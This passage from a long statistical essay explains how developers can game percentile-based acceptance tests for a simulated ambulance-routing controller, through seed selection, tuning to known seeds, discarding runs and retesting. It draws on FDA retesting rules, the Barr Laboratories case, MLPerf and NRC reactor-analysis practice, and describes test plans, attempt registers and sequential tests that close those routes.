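Picking individual runs after seeing their results is more reliable for the developer than repeating the whole test, because each repeat can still fail. If the controller breaks the limit in 10% of its runs, the developer can collect 59 clean runs by making about 66 (59/0.9) and leaving out the exceedances. If it breaks the limit in half its runs, the developer needs about 118.

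A longer test therefore doesn't stop a developer from keeping only the clean runs. If the city doubles the required number of runs, the developer makes twice as many and again discards the failures. A longer test does help against a developer who waits for an unbroken clean stretch, because each added run multiplies the difficulty.

The selection can be hard to see. Many simulation scripts derive the seeds of all their runs from one master seed. A developer can try master seeds in order until one, say 12, produces a clean test, and then report only that test. A list of individually chosen seeds such as 3, 8 and 17 might lead the city to ask about the missing numbers, but a single master seed gives it less reason to ask. Trying different master seeds is the same as repeating the whole test, so the repeated-attempt formula applies and a longer test does help.

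In machine learning, the seed can also change the product. It sets a neural network's starting values and the order of its training data, so each seed produces a slightly different network. In 2021 the computer scientist David Picard trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 different seeds. Their accuracy did not vary much overall, but he found that seeds that did much better or much worse than average were surprisingly easy to find. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 lies nearly four standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who publishes only that result can make an ordinary method look like an improvement. The researcher can at least release the lucky network, whereas a traffic controller's lucky test seeds do not carry over to real traffic.

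Choosing scenarios after seeing the results can be even more damaging. The earlier controller that does badly on trips over the city's only bridge has an overall exceedance probability of 6.7%, so it passes the 59-run test 1.7% of the time. If the developer sees the bad bridge results and declares bridge trips outside the scope of the test, the exceedance probability over the remaining scenarios is 1%, and the controller passes 55% of the time.

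Here a longer test makes the wrong verdict more likely. The controller passes the 311-run plan less than 1% of the time with the bridge included and 99.9% of the time with it left out, because 311 runs are enough to show reliably that it does well everywhere else. Leaving out the bridge could be legitimate if ambulances never used it, but the city can judge that without seeing the test results.

### Tuning the system to known seeds

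A city may publish its 59 test scenarios and seeds so that every developer faces the same conditions. This stops developers from choosing their own seeds, but it lets them tune their controllers to the test. A run normally gives the same result every time if the controller, simulator, scenario and seed are fixed. The developer can therefore find the runs that exceed 50 seconds and adjust the controller until they no longer do.

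The 10% controller breaks the limit in about six of 59 runs. Suppose the developer adds six rules, each of which recognises the opening traffic pattern of one bad run and holds a particular light green. The controller then passes the city's test every time. Those patterns hardly ever recur on new calls, so the controller still breaks the limit in nearly 10% of runs.

The developer can do the same with 10,000 published runs, which would need about 1,000 such rules. An optimisation program can write them, though doing it by hand would be tedious. A controller's perfect score on known seeds is little evidence of how it will perform on others, unless there are more cases than it can memorise.

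A simple controller can't memorise much, however. Suppose it has only 1,000 possible settings and the developer tries them all on the published runs. A single non-compliant setting completes *n* clean runs with a probability of at most 0.95^*n*, so the chance that any of them does is at most 1,000 × 0.95^*n*. With 194 runs, that is below 5%. For a controller with so few settings, a longer test is still a defence. For one that can store a separate response to each case, it is not. (This assumes that the city drew the published scenarios and seeds at random and that nobody can add settings later.)

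A developer can also adapt a system to a test without knowing the exact cases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* quotes the Chatbot Arena study, which reports that the site removes fewer proprietary models than open ones and shows them more often. Developers of proprietary models can therefore collect more data on what Arena's users ask and prefer. The study calls the result "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality". Drawing new prompts of the same kind would not remove this advantage, just as new seeds would not reveal that a traffic controller works only in the simulator.

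### Discarding bad runs as simulator faults

Simulators sometimes produce faulty runs. For example, two simulated vehicles may block each other forever at a junction where real drivers would reverse, leaving the ambulance behind them with a recorded delay of an hour. It is reasonable to discard such a run, but a developer who looks for faults only in runs that exceed the limit will discard only bad results.

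Suppose the developer discards a share *d* of all exceedances and replaces each discarded run with a new one. The exceedance probability among the runs that remain is then

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

For the 10% controller with four in five exceedances discarded, this gives 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. The table shows that controller's computed pass rates under three plans.

| Exceedances discarded | 10 runs, none allowed | 59 runs, none allowed | 311 runs, at most nine |
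|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 58% | 4% | 3% |
| Four in five | 80% | 27% | 86% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 52% | 99.7% |

If the developer discards half the exceedances, the remaining rate is 5.3%, and the controller still fails a longer test. If the developer discards more than about 53%, the remaining rate drops below 5%. More runs then make the controller more likely to pass, because the discarding has lowered the rate that the test measures.

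A developer can exploit a short test without lying. An engineer who expects the controller to work will look closely at a ten-minute delay and find something odd, because complicated simulations usually contain oddities. The same engineer is unlikely to examine a run that ended after 20 seconds, even if part of the traffic never loaded and the ambulance drove on an empty road.

### Retesting drugs until they pass

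Drug makers have faced the same temptation for decades. Before selling a batch, a company tests samples from it, for instance to check that the tablets contain between 90% and 110% of the stated amount of active ingredient. During inspections, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some firms repeated a failed test until it passed, then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this "testing into compliance" and objects to it as unscientific.

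Suppose a batch contains 89% of the stated amount, and the laboratory's measurements vary around that figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single test then has a 16% chance of giving a result of 90% or more. With five tests, the chance of getting at least one such result is 58%.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey considered the practice in 1993, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. The FDA had inspected Barr, a drug maker, in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and had repeatedly criticised how it investigated failed tests. The government argued that one result outside the limits is enough to fail a batch, unless the company can show that the result is invalid. Barr counted a batch as failed only if further tests confirmed the bad result.

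Judge Wolin rejected both positions. He called the government's rule extreme because one bad tablet among a million tested would fail the batch. But he held that a company may retest only after it has begun investigating the failure, and that it must set an end point for testing in its written procedure. If the investigation finds an analyst's error, a retest can replace the original result. If it finds a manufacturing problem, further tests cannot make the batch good. If it finds nothing, the company must do enough retests to outweigh the failure. The judge wrote, based on an FDA inspector's testimony, that three passes out of four or five out of six are not enough, but that seven out of eight might be.

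After an inconclusive investigation, Barr required only that two more analysts retest the sample. It released the batch if both new results and the average of all three were within the limits. The judge rejected this procedure. With a lower limit of 90, for example, results of 89, 91 and 91 would have passed, even though the differences could be measurement error and the true value could just as well be 89.

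A rule like Barr's would do less harm to the city's test than unlimited retesting. Suppose a controller that fails the 59-run test must pass two further tests to be accepted. A controller just over the limit then passes with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × *a*², which is 5.1%, compared with 4.8% for a single test. If one pass in three attempts were enough, the probability would be 14%. Under a rule fixed in advance, the risk depends mainly on how many passes the developer needs. The city can calculate that risk, but not if the developer decides after each failure whether to try again.

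The FDA guidance likewise tells companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to results. If the investigation finds no error in the laboratory or the calculations, the company has no scientific basis for replacing a failing result with a passing one, and must consider both. The guidance also warns against averaging failing and passing results. A failing result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm the failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but suggest that the measurements are unreliable. A traffic developer could similarly average 95th percentiles of 53 and 46 seconds from two tests and report 49.5 seconds.

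The city's test is more like a drug test for content uniformity, which checks whether the drug is evenly distributed among the tablets, than a chemical test for strength. A strength test estimates one number, and its failures may be measurement errors. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, failing and passing uniformity results do not contradict each other, and a few passing retests do not rule out an uneven batch. The FDA does not allow statistical outlier tests for uniformity because an extreme value may be an accurate measurement of an uneven product. An extreme delay in the city's test may also be accurate, so it should not be discarded as an outlier.

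The court ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had validated how it made them. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a later consent order also required the company to report failing results on products it reintroduced, even when the cause was unknown. It could leave out only results that it had clearly documented as laboratory errors. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* quotes an FDA official who called inadequate responses to failing results "a common theme" of the agency's major enforcement actions over two to three years.

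### Innocent reasons for another test

A developer may have a good reason to ask for another test. The controller may meet the requirement but have failed by chance, the simulator may have been faulty, or the engineers may have fixed a real problem.

To support a claim of bad luck, the developer can show the results of every attempt. Suppose the developer ran five 10-run tests, for a total of 50 runs. The chance of five or more exceedances in those runs is only 0.3% if the controller's exceedance rate is 2%, but 57% if the rate is 10%. Five exceedances would therefore be strong evidence against bad luck, even if one of the five tests was clean. The city cannot make this comparison if the developer presents only the clean test.

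A developer who claims a simulator fault should be able to name an event, such as a missing traffic file or a crashed server, that would count as a fault whatever the delay had been. Similarly, the FDA lets a company invalidate a result only if it has observed and documented an event in the test that can reasonably explain that result. Analysts who notice an obvious error, such as a spilled sample, must record it at once and should not finish the test just to see the result.

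The FDA also advises laboratories to keep the original test solutions so that investigators can examine them again. A simulated run is easier to re-examine, because the developer can repair the simulator and rerun the same scenario with the same seed. If the supposed fault caused the delay, the delay should fall. If it stays above 50 seconds, the exceedance counts. A developer who reruns the scenario with a new seed instead learns nothing about the fault, and will usually get a delay within the limit whether or not the fault was the cause.

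The city should also ask whether the developer looked for the same fault in the clean runs. If faults struck at random, only about one in ten of the 10% controller's discarded runs would be an exceedance, and the chance that five discarded runs are all exceedances would be one in 100,000. Some faults lengthen delays, as the blocked junction does, so this pattern does not prove that the developer cheated, but it gives the city reason to examine how the developer chose the runs to discard. Frequent faults are also a warning in themselves. The FDA expects laboratory errors to be relatively rare and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, equipment or work.

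If the engineers have fixed a real problem, the version history should show a change to the controller between the two tests, and the engineers should be able to explain why the old version was slow in the runs that failed. The new version should then get its own full test, which should not count the old version's runs. Changes unrelated to the failures suggest that the developer is submitting variants until one passes.

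Testing the new version on fresh seeds shows whether the engineers solved the problem or only tuned the controller to the failed runs. A real improvement should show in both the known and the fresh runs. Suppose the new version has no exceedances in the 59 known runs and six in 59 fresh ones. If its exceedance probability were the same for both sets, all six would fall among the fresh runs only 1.4% of the time (computed).

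Some innocent cases will still look suspicious. In one of the FDA's examples, a batch first tests at 89.5% and then gives seven results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, and the manufacturing records show nothing unusual. The company may release the batch, because the later results agree closely and the product's other tests and history support them. Seven of the eight results pass, the ratio that the judge in the Barr case thought might be enough.

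A city can't apply that reasoning directly to its controller. After one exceedance, a controller that breaks the limit in 10% of runs still has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of staying within it for the next seven. Seven clean runs also don't show that the exceedance was an error, since both results can be correct for the same controller.

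## Which testing rules close these routes?

Most of these routes depend on a choice the developer makes after seeing results, such as when to stop, which attempt to submit or which runs to discard. The city can close these routes by requiring the developer to make those choices beforehand, or by making them itself.

### Fixing the plan before the first run

The test plan has to specify the scenarios covered, the simulator version and what happens after a failure, as well as the run count and the exceedances allowed. Otherwise the developer could add runs or leave out the bridge. Writing this down takes almost no effort, but it makes the test rigid. If a new hospital opens halfway through and changes the ambulance routes, the city has to start a new test.

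The plan should also name the calculation that determines whether a system passes, since the same 20 delays can pass under one definition of the percentile and fail under another. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of methods for shrinking language models, followed such a rule, which checked whether any two seeds gave different winners. In three cases they did, although the average over five seeds gave the same winner in more than 95% of resampled data sets. The paper reports that stability as supporting evidence and leaves the rule's result unchanged.

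Evaluators need to follow the same rules. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, raised its pass mark from 90% to 95% after its evaluators had seen results. The change made it harder to show that a model passes and easier to show that it fails. The paper lists this as a limitation. So far it hasn't affected the verdict on the leading model, which answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, because the confidence interval for its score, 87.1% to 96.0%, includes both pass marks. But the benchmark also sets no maximum number of questions and doesn't correct for repeated checks. Its evaluators could therefore keep adding questions until the interval cleared the mark, as a developer does when extending a failed test.

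Committing to a test plan in advance does not make up for too few runs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies whether a language model loses ability if the automatic checker used in its training accepts some wrong answers. The researchers set the largest acceptable loss at 1.5 percentage points before collecting any pilot data, but with five seeds they could not reliably detect a loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Likewise, a 10-run test passes too many bad controllers even if the city announces it in advance.

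### Drawing the seeds after the system is frozen

The city can stop developers from choosing lucky seeds or tuning the controller to known ones by waiting to draw the scenarios and seeds until it has the final controller. Before the draw, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Special rules for old test cases won't help the controller on new ones.

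Developers will rehearse in private, perhaps with thousands of runs and dozens of variants. This does not weaken the test, because the version they submit can't depend on seeds the city has not yet drawn. A non-compliant version therefore still has at most a 5% chance of passing. Rehearsal also helps the city, because developers can find bad controllers before submitting them.

Rehearsal becomes a problem when the official test runs unsupervised on the developer's own computers, because the developer can then call every failed attempt a rehearsal. The city therefore has to run the test itself or watch it, which means paying for the computing and persuading the developer to hand over software it may consider a trade secret.

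The city may also want the controller to pass, perhaps because it has promised faster ambulances, or it may hire a consultant who hopes for more work from the developer. Either could draw seeds repeatedly until the controller passes. To prevent this, the plan can name a public number that neither side controls, such as the result of the first lottery draw after the handover, and a formula that turns it into the master seed. Anyone with the software can later repeat the test and check the verdict. The evaluator still chooses the simulator and the population of scenarios, so outsiders need to see those choices too.

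### Sharing the risk among several attempts

By keeping a register of every official attempt, the city can detect a developer who repeats the test until it passes. The city enters each attempt before drawing its seeds and counts an abandoned attempt as a failure. But if each attempt has a 5% consumer's risk (the chance that an unsafe system passes), an unsafe system still has up to about a 15% chance of passing at least one of three recorded attempts. To keep 95% confidence for the whole series, the city has to divide the 5% among the attempts.

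If it allows *m* attempts with equal shares and no exceedances, each attempt needs enough runs that

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05 / *m*

For three attempts, *n* must be at least ln(0.05/3) / ln(0.95) = 79.8, so each needs 80 runs. A controller just over the limit then has a 1.65% chance of passing each attempt. Its chance of passing at least one is at most the sum of the three separate chances, 4.96%.

The table gives the computed run counts, along with the chance that a good controller, with 1% exceedances, passes at least once.

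| Attempts permitted | Runs per attempt | Good controller passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 55% |
| 3 | 80 | 83% |
| 10 | 104 | 99% |

The city can allow any number of attempts if it halves the permitted risk each time, from 2.5% for the first attempt to 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third and so on. The total risk then never exceeds 5%. The first four attempts need 72, 86, 99 and 113 runs. Each later attempt needs 13 or 14 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 194.

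The bound holds even if the developer changes the controller between attempts. Each attempt uses fresh seeds, so a non-compliant version's chance of passing is at most that attempt's share of the 5% risk, whatever the developer learned from earlier failures. These chances can be added even if the attempts are not independent or test different software, so under the three-attempt plan, the chance that any non-compliant version passes is at most 5%.

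The sum covers only the attempts the city knows about. A developer who secretly takes the 80-run test 20 times with a controller just over the limit has a 28% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9835^20). Renaming the product or founding a new company to get a new allowance has the same effect. The city therefore needs a rule for when a controller counts as a new product, and developers may dispute it. The halving scheme makes these disputes less important, since a developer who has failed can always try again with a somewhat longer test.

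Retesting an unchanged controller is a poor use of computing time. A controller that exceeds the limit in 1% of runs has an 83% chance of passing at least one of three 80-run tests, which can take 240 runs in total. It has an 87% chance of passing a single 124-run test that allows up to two exceedances. The main reason to allow retests is that engineers fix problems between them.

These rules don't limit the risk across developers. If 20 developers each submit a controller just over the limit to a single 59-run test, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. To keep that chance to 5%, the city would need 117 runs from each. The longer test makes sense if one bad controller could do great harm, but it also rejects more good ones.

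### Holding scenarios back

Fresh seeds take little time to generate, but a modeller may need weeks to build a new scenario. The city may therefore keep a set of scenarios secret and use it for several attempts. Secrecy prevents developers from tuning to known conditions, or from declaring the bridge out of scope because they have seen its results. It also makes a failure harder to repair, because the engineers can't see which case went wrong unless the city reveals part of the set.

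How much a developer learns from a reused set of runs depends on what the city reports. Suppose the city uses the same secret runs for three attempts and reports only whether the controller passed. When writing the second version, the developer knows only that the first one failed on those runs. The developer could therefore have written the second version, and likewise the third, before testing began. Only three versions are tested on the set, so the earlier sum applies and 80 runs are enough.

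If the city also reports the number of exceedances, the developer can prepare a different second version for each possible number. With *n* runs there are up to *n* possible second versions and *n*² possible third ones. To be safe against all of them, the test needs

(1 + *n* + *n*²) × 0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

which takes 278 runs. And if the city reveals which runs failed, in enough detail to recognise them, the secret set protects it no better than a published one.

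This arithmetic holds only if nobody leaks the scenarios, and over time a contractor or former employee might. A city with a large stock of scenarios could use different ones for each attempt and publish them afterwards. Developers could then learn from their failures without seeing the scenarios in the next test, but the city would have to keep paying for new ones.

### Counting faulty runs

A developer who is allowed to discard exceedances as simulator faults can get an unsafe system through a test of any length. The strict remedy counts every faulty run as an exceedance unless the developer shows that a fault unrelated to the controller caused the result. The plan can list automatic checks for such faults, such as a missing traffic file, and require them on every run before anyone sees the delay, so that runs without an exceedance get the same scrutiny as slow ones.

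The strict rule makes good controllers fail more often when the simulator is unreliable. Suppose the simulator crashes in 1% of runs, for reasons nobody can establish. A controller with a 1% exceedance rate then passes the 59-run test 31% of the time instead of 55%, and the 124-run plan 55% of the time instead of 87%. If the city supplies the simulator, the developer's controller can fail because of the city's mistakes. Both sides should therefore run the simulator on an existing controller first and fix any faults they find.

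NVIDIA describes an automatic test that sometimes failed healthy computer clusters. The test measured how long users of a language model wait for an answer to start, with a limit of one second on the 99th percentile. Some runs gave 9 to 45 seconds. The engineers found no hardware failure and traced the bad results to mismatched software versions, a process that occasionally stalled, and a limit that was too tight for such a heavy load. Measurements ruled out their first suspicion, that programs were competing for the processor.

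The city's rule would excuse a run that failed because of the mismatched software, since investigators can document the mismatch, correct it and repeat the run. It would not excuse a run for a random stall that could also happen in service. A limit that is too tight is not a fault in any run, and objections to it should be raised before the test.

### Tests that may stop at any time

A fixed plan can waste runs. If a controller exceeds the limit five times in the first 20 of 311 planned runs, testers would gain little from running the rest. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets testers decide after each run whether to pass the system, fail it or keep testing, and still limits the risks of passing an unsafe system and failing a safe one.

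Suppose the city wants to reject controllers with an exceedance rate at the 5% limit and accept those with a rate of 2%. After each run, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far are at 2% than at 5%. This ratio starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, about 1.03, and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The controller passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 0.1.

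A controller passes after 97 runs if it has had no exceedances, after 127 if it has had one, and after 158 if it has had two. It fails if the third exceedance comes within the first 17 runs, or the fourth within the first 47.

The boundary of 20 keeps the consumer's risk to 5%. For a controller exactly at the limit, the next run multiplies the ratio by 1 on average, since 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 0.98 + 0.02. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. For a controller above the limit, the bets are worse than fair. The same argument in reverse gives a controller with 2% exceedances at most a 1 in 10 chance of failing. (Wald's usual boundaries for these risks, 18 and 0.105,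 lie slightly closer together but keep to the risks only approximately.)

The fixed plan with the same risks needs 311 runs. By approximate calculation, Wald's test needs an average of about 215 for a controller with 2% exceedances and about 40 for one with 10%. A flawless controller needs 97 runs to pass, compared with 59 under the shortest plan. The shortest plan is a special case of Wald's test in which "good" means no exceedances at all. Each clean run then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/0.95, so the ratio passes 20 at the 59th run, and a single exceedance reduces it to zero.

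An unlucky series can go on for many hundreds of runs. The city may set a maximum number of runs and count a test that is still undecided at that point as a failure. This rejects a few more good controllers but can't pass more bad ones.

Wald's test checks a single limit. The city may also want a running estimate of the 95th percentile in seconds. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, construct one by applying a sequential test to every possible value of the percentile and keeping the values that the test has not rejected. These values form a *confidence sequence*, a range that the analyst updates after every run. With 95% confidence, the range contains the true percentile after every run, not just after one chosen in advance, so the developer may stop for any reason or quote the range from an earlier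 run.

This freedom costs many runs. In one of Howard and Ramdas's formulas, the upper end of the range after *t* runs is the sample percentile at 0.95 + *f*, where

*f* = 1.5 × √(0.95 × 0.05 × *ℓ*) + 0.8 × *ℓ*

*ℓ* = [1.4 × ln(ln(2.1 × *t*)) + ln(10/0.05)] / *t*

The range has no upper end until *f* falls to 0.05, which takes 573 runs, compared with 59 for a fixed plan. After 2,000 runs, the upper end is at most 50 seconds if no more than 51 runs exceeded the limit, whereas a fixed plan of 2,000 runs allows 83 exceedances (computed). This is partly because the formula also covers the lower end of the range, which the city doesn't need. Howard and Ramdas note that users can tune such ranges for a planned number of runs, but for a simple pass or fail, Wald's test needs fewer runs.

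*AdapBench* (2026) uses a similar range to detect changes in the speed of software. It stops a benchmark as soon as the range shows a change of more than 3%, or when further measurements are unlikely to be conclusive. If time runs out first, it switches to an ordinary confidence interval, which is more likely to detect a real change than the range that allows constant checking. A city that copied this switch would give the developer two chances to pass. If each chance carried a 5% risk of error, the total risk could approach 10%, so the city would have to divide the 5% between them to stay within its limit.

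### MLPerf's queries and seeds

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for hardware and software that run machine-learning models, combines several of these rules. In its server test, a program called LoadGen sends queries at random times, as visitors to a website would. For image tasks, the original rules let no more than 1% of the queries take longer than a set limit. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, calculate the number of queries as

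*N* = *z*² × *q* × (1 − *q*) / *e*², with *e* = (1 − *q*) / 20

Here *q* is the percentile, *e* is the tolerated error in the share of queries, and *z* is 2.576 for 99% confidence. For the 99th percentile, *e* is 0.0005 and *N* is 262,742. MLPerf rounds this up to 270,336, the next multiple of 8,192.

By contrast, 459 clean runs would support a claim about the 99th percentile with 99% confidence. MLPerf needs so many more because it measures the share of slow queries to within 0.05 percentage points, and companies want to load their systems up to the limit. Under its rule, a system with exactly 1% slow queries passes about half the time, and one with 1.05% passes about 0.5% of the time (computed). The formula assumes that the 270,336 queries are independent, but they come from a single run, and a server that falls behind delays several in a row. They may therefore carry less information than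 independent queries would.

The original rules required five server runs and reported the worst, so a developer could not submit the best of five. Reddi and colleagues write that the multistream test, which imitates a vehicle with several cameras, needed only one run because even that would take 2.5 to 7 hours. In 2022, the organisation behind MLPerf shortened the tests. In *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where’s Everybody Else?* (Russell, 2022), its executive director said that a rule change let nearly every benchmark finish in under 10 minutes, which helped people who test devices as small as a Raspberry Pi.

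Under MLCommons' *Submission Rules*, the server test now uses "early stopping", which Dell Technologies describes as a threshold number of queries after which the test may end. In a recent example of AMD's output, the software checks early stopping separately from the minimum duration and minimum number of queries, so a very short lucky run does not count.

MLPerf's rules on seeds are weaker than the city's. LoadGen's seed determines the traffic, and under MLPerf's submission rules a working-group chair distributes the official seeds on the Friday before the week of submission. Companies therefore have the seeds for about a week, long enough to run a 10-minute test around 1,000 times. They have to submit only one performance run per scenario, so they could pick the fastest. Luck probably changes the result only slightly, because each run has thousands of queries, but tuning to the seed could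 matter more. MLPerf prohibits this tuning, and the original rules include a check that repeats the test with other seeds and compares the performance.

Competitors enforce the rules. Each company that submits results has one vote on the review committee, even on objections to its own results. MLPerf justifies this in its rules as a balance of interests, and rivals have the knowledge and the motive to find violations. Reddi and colleagues report that first-round reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results in the stricter division, and that MLPerf published 166 of those results. But rivals could agree to overlook a trick they all use, and the committee's deliberations are confidential.

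Some results also go through an audit. Under Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, the auditor can choose which tests to repeat, and a difference of more than 2% counts as material. To detect stored answers, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly. A system that doesn't use stored answers then gives worse answers at about the same speed.

MLPerf has no public register of attempts. Companies may withdraw results until late in the review, after they have seen a summary of everyone's results. Withdrawals matter less while there are only two rounds a year, because a company has to wait months to try again. But according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a newer suite, MLPerf Endpoints, accepts submissions continuously.

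Test time also limits how strict a percentile MLPerf can require. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks, because a stricter one could lengthen a test from about a day to weeks. Under the 2019 formula, the 99.9th percentile would take about 2.65 million queries (computed). The suite uses the 90th percentile for an in-car language model, which isn't safety-critical.

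### Declared seeds in reactor safety

US nuclear regulators restrict how analysts choose seeds when they use FULL SPECTRUM LOCA, a Westinghouse method for simulating the loss of a reactor's cooling water. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for Westinghouse Electric Company Topical WCAP-16996-P/WCAP-16996-NP* (2016) sets 15 conditions on the method, which Kobelak, Barber and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Adaptation of the FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology*. One condition requires analysts to declare and document the seeds and inputs before they run the uncertainty analysis, and forbids them to change the seeds afterwards. The public version blacks out another item that they must declare, so outsiders can't tell whether it is the number of runs.

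The analysts may change the inputs after a bad result, for instance by assuming a narrower range of operating conditions that the plant must then stay within. If they do this to meet the limits, they must report the changes, the reasons and the preliminary results that led to them. Like a register of attempts, this report lets the NRC see that the first analysis predicted too high a temperature, and ask whether the change makes the plant safer or only improves the figures.

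Another condition requires two complete analyses of large pipe breaks, one with power from the grid and one without it, and both must meet the limits. An analyst therefore can't submit only the better one, and the second analysis doesn't raise the consumer's risk.

The NRC's condition leaves two gaps that would close if the evaluator drew fresh seeds. According to the summary, the analysts declare the seeds, so someone could try several in private and declare the best. The seeds also stay fixed when the inputs change, so analysts could adjust the inputs until those particular runs pass. Inputs such as operating ranges can't be fitted to the runs nearly as closely as a controller with a special rule for every run, and keeping the seeds makes it easier to see the effect of changing the inputs. But the runs after a change are no longer independent evidence, so the NRC has to rely on the reported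 changes.

Kobelak and colleagues propose extending the method to predict whether the metal tubes that hold the fuel will burst. They keep the declaration of seeds and inputs but treat the requirement to report preliminary results as not applicable. Without those results, a reviewer can't tell whether the analysts tried one set of inputs or ten before passing.

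## Can a tail claim be supported with fewer runs?

Rules against picking favourable results help prevent bias, but they don't make a test shorter. Length is hardly a problem for the city's 95th-percentile limit, because 59 runs usually take little computing time, but it is a serious problem for rarer events. Suppose the city also worries about gridlock that traps an ambulance for ten minutes, and wants this to happen in at most one run in a million.

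### What plain simulation costs

If gridlock has probability *p*, the number of gridlocked runs among *n* averages *np*, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(*np*). To reduce it to 10%, the developer needs 100 gridlocked runs on average, which takes 100/*p* runs, or 100 million when *p* is one in a million. At ten seconds per run, one processor would need almost 32 years. Showing only that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million runs without gridlock, by the rule of three, or nearly a year on the same processor.

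Language model developers have the same difficulty. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a response with a probability of one in a million could occur about 2,500 times a day. They say that reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes around a million samples. Even a million samples would contain only ten such responses on average, which gives a relative standard error of 32%.

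Every method that uses fewer runs makes an assumption in place of the missing ones, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Fitting a distribution

Counting exceedances uses only one fact about each delay, whether it is over the limit. Hanson and Beard point out that distribution-free methods waste most of the information that the computer time has paid for. A fitted distribution uses all of it. If the delays follow a bell curve, the developer can take the mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s* of the runs and report the tolerance limit

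*x̄* + *k* × *s*

The factor *k* must be large enough that the limit lies above the true percentile in 95% of tests, even though *x̄* and *s* may differ from the true mean and standard deviation. It equals *t*/√*n*, where *t* is the 95th percentile of a noncentral *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality *z*√*n*. The value *z* is the true percentile's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is 1.645 for a claim about the 95th percentile.

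| Runs | *k* for the 95th percentile | *k* for the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 3.98 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 3.30 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 3.06 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 2.33 |

Twenty runs with a mean of 28 seconds and a standard deviation of 8 give an upper limit of 28 + 2.40 × 8 = 47.2 seconds, which supports the city's 50-second claim at 95/95. If we only counted how many runs stayed within 50 seconds, twenty out of twenty would support the claim with only 64% confidence.

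This saving is real when the delays follow a bell curve. For a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, the limit from 20 runs averages 53.6 seconds, about the same as the largest of 59 delays. With many runs, a fit can also come much closer to the true percentile. Hallee and Metzroth report an error of about 3% in either direction for a fitted method with 1,200 runs, compared with an average overshoot of 21% for the 153-run limit. But the fitted method can also underestimate the percentile, which is unsafe.

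A fitted curve can badly misestimate a high percentile if it has the wrong shape. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 seconds, so most are short and a few are very long. The standard deviation is then also 15 seconds. A bell curve fitted to unlimited data puts the 99th percentile at 15 + 2.326 × 15 = 49.9 seconds, so the controller would appear to meet a 50-second limit at that percentile. But 3.6% of delays exceed 49.9 seconds (e^−3.326), and the true 99th percentile is 69 seconds. More runs can't correct this error, because the mean and standard deviation are already exact.

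The error also grows further into the tail. About 10.2% of runs exceed the same fit's "90th percentile", close to the intended 10%, but its "one in a million" delay occurs about once in 315 runs. A developer who checks the fit where there is plenty of data will therefore find little wrong with it.

Hanson and Beard nevertheless recommend fitting a distribution in some cases, such as when 2,000 simulated flights all fall well within the safe range but are too few to verify a failure limit of one in a million by counting. They warn that the estimate will be very uncertain, that the error from choosing the wrong distribution is hard to control, and that tests for normality sometimes accept data that are not normal. Such tests also use only the delays that occurred. If gridlock occurs in one run in 1,000, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing none, and a bell curve may fit the other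 delays perfectly.

### Extreme values above a threshold

For data that don't follow a bell curve, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting only the tail, say the outlying 10%. *Extreme value theory* supplies a formula for this. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold *u* come to follow a *generalised Pareto distribution* as the threshold rises. The chance of a delay above *x* is then approximately

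P(delay > *x*) ≈ *r* × (1 + *ξ* × (*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *r* is the share of runs above the threshold, *σ* sets the scale of the excesses, and *ξ* (xi) sets the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is 0, the formula becomes exponential, *r* × e^(−(*x* − *u*)/*σ*). A positive *ξ* means a heavier tail, and a negative one means that there is a longest possible delay.

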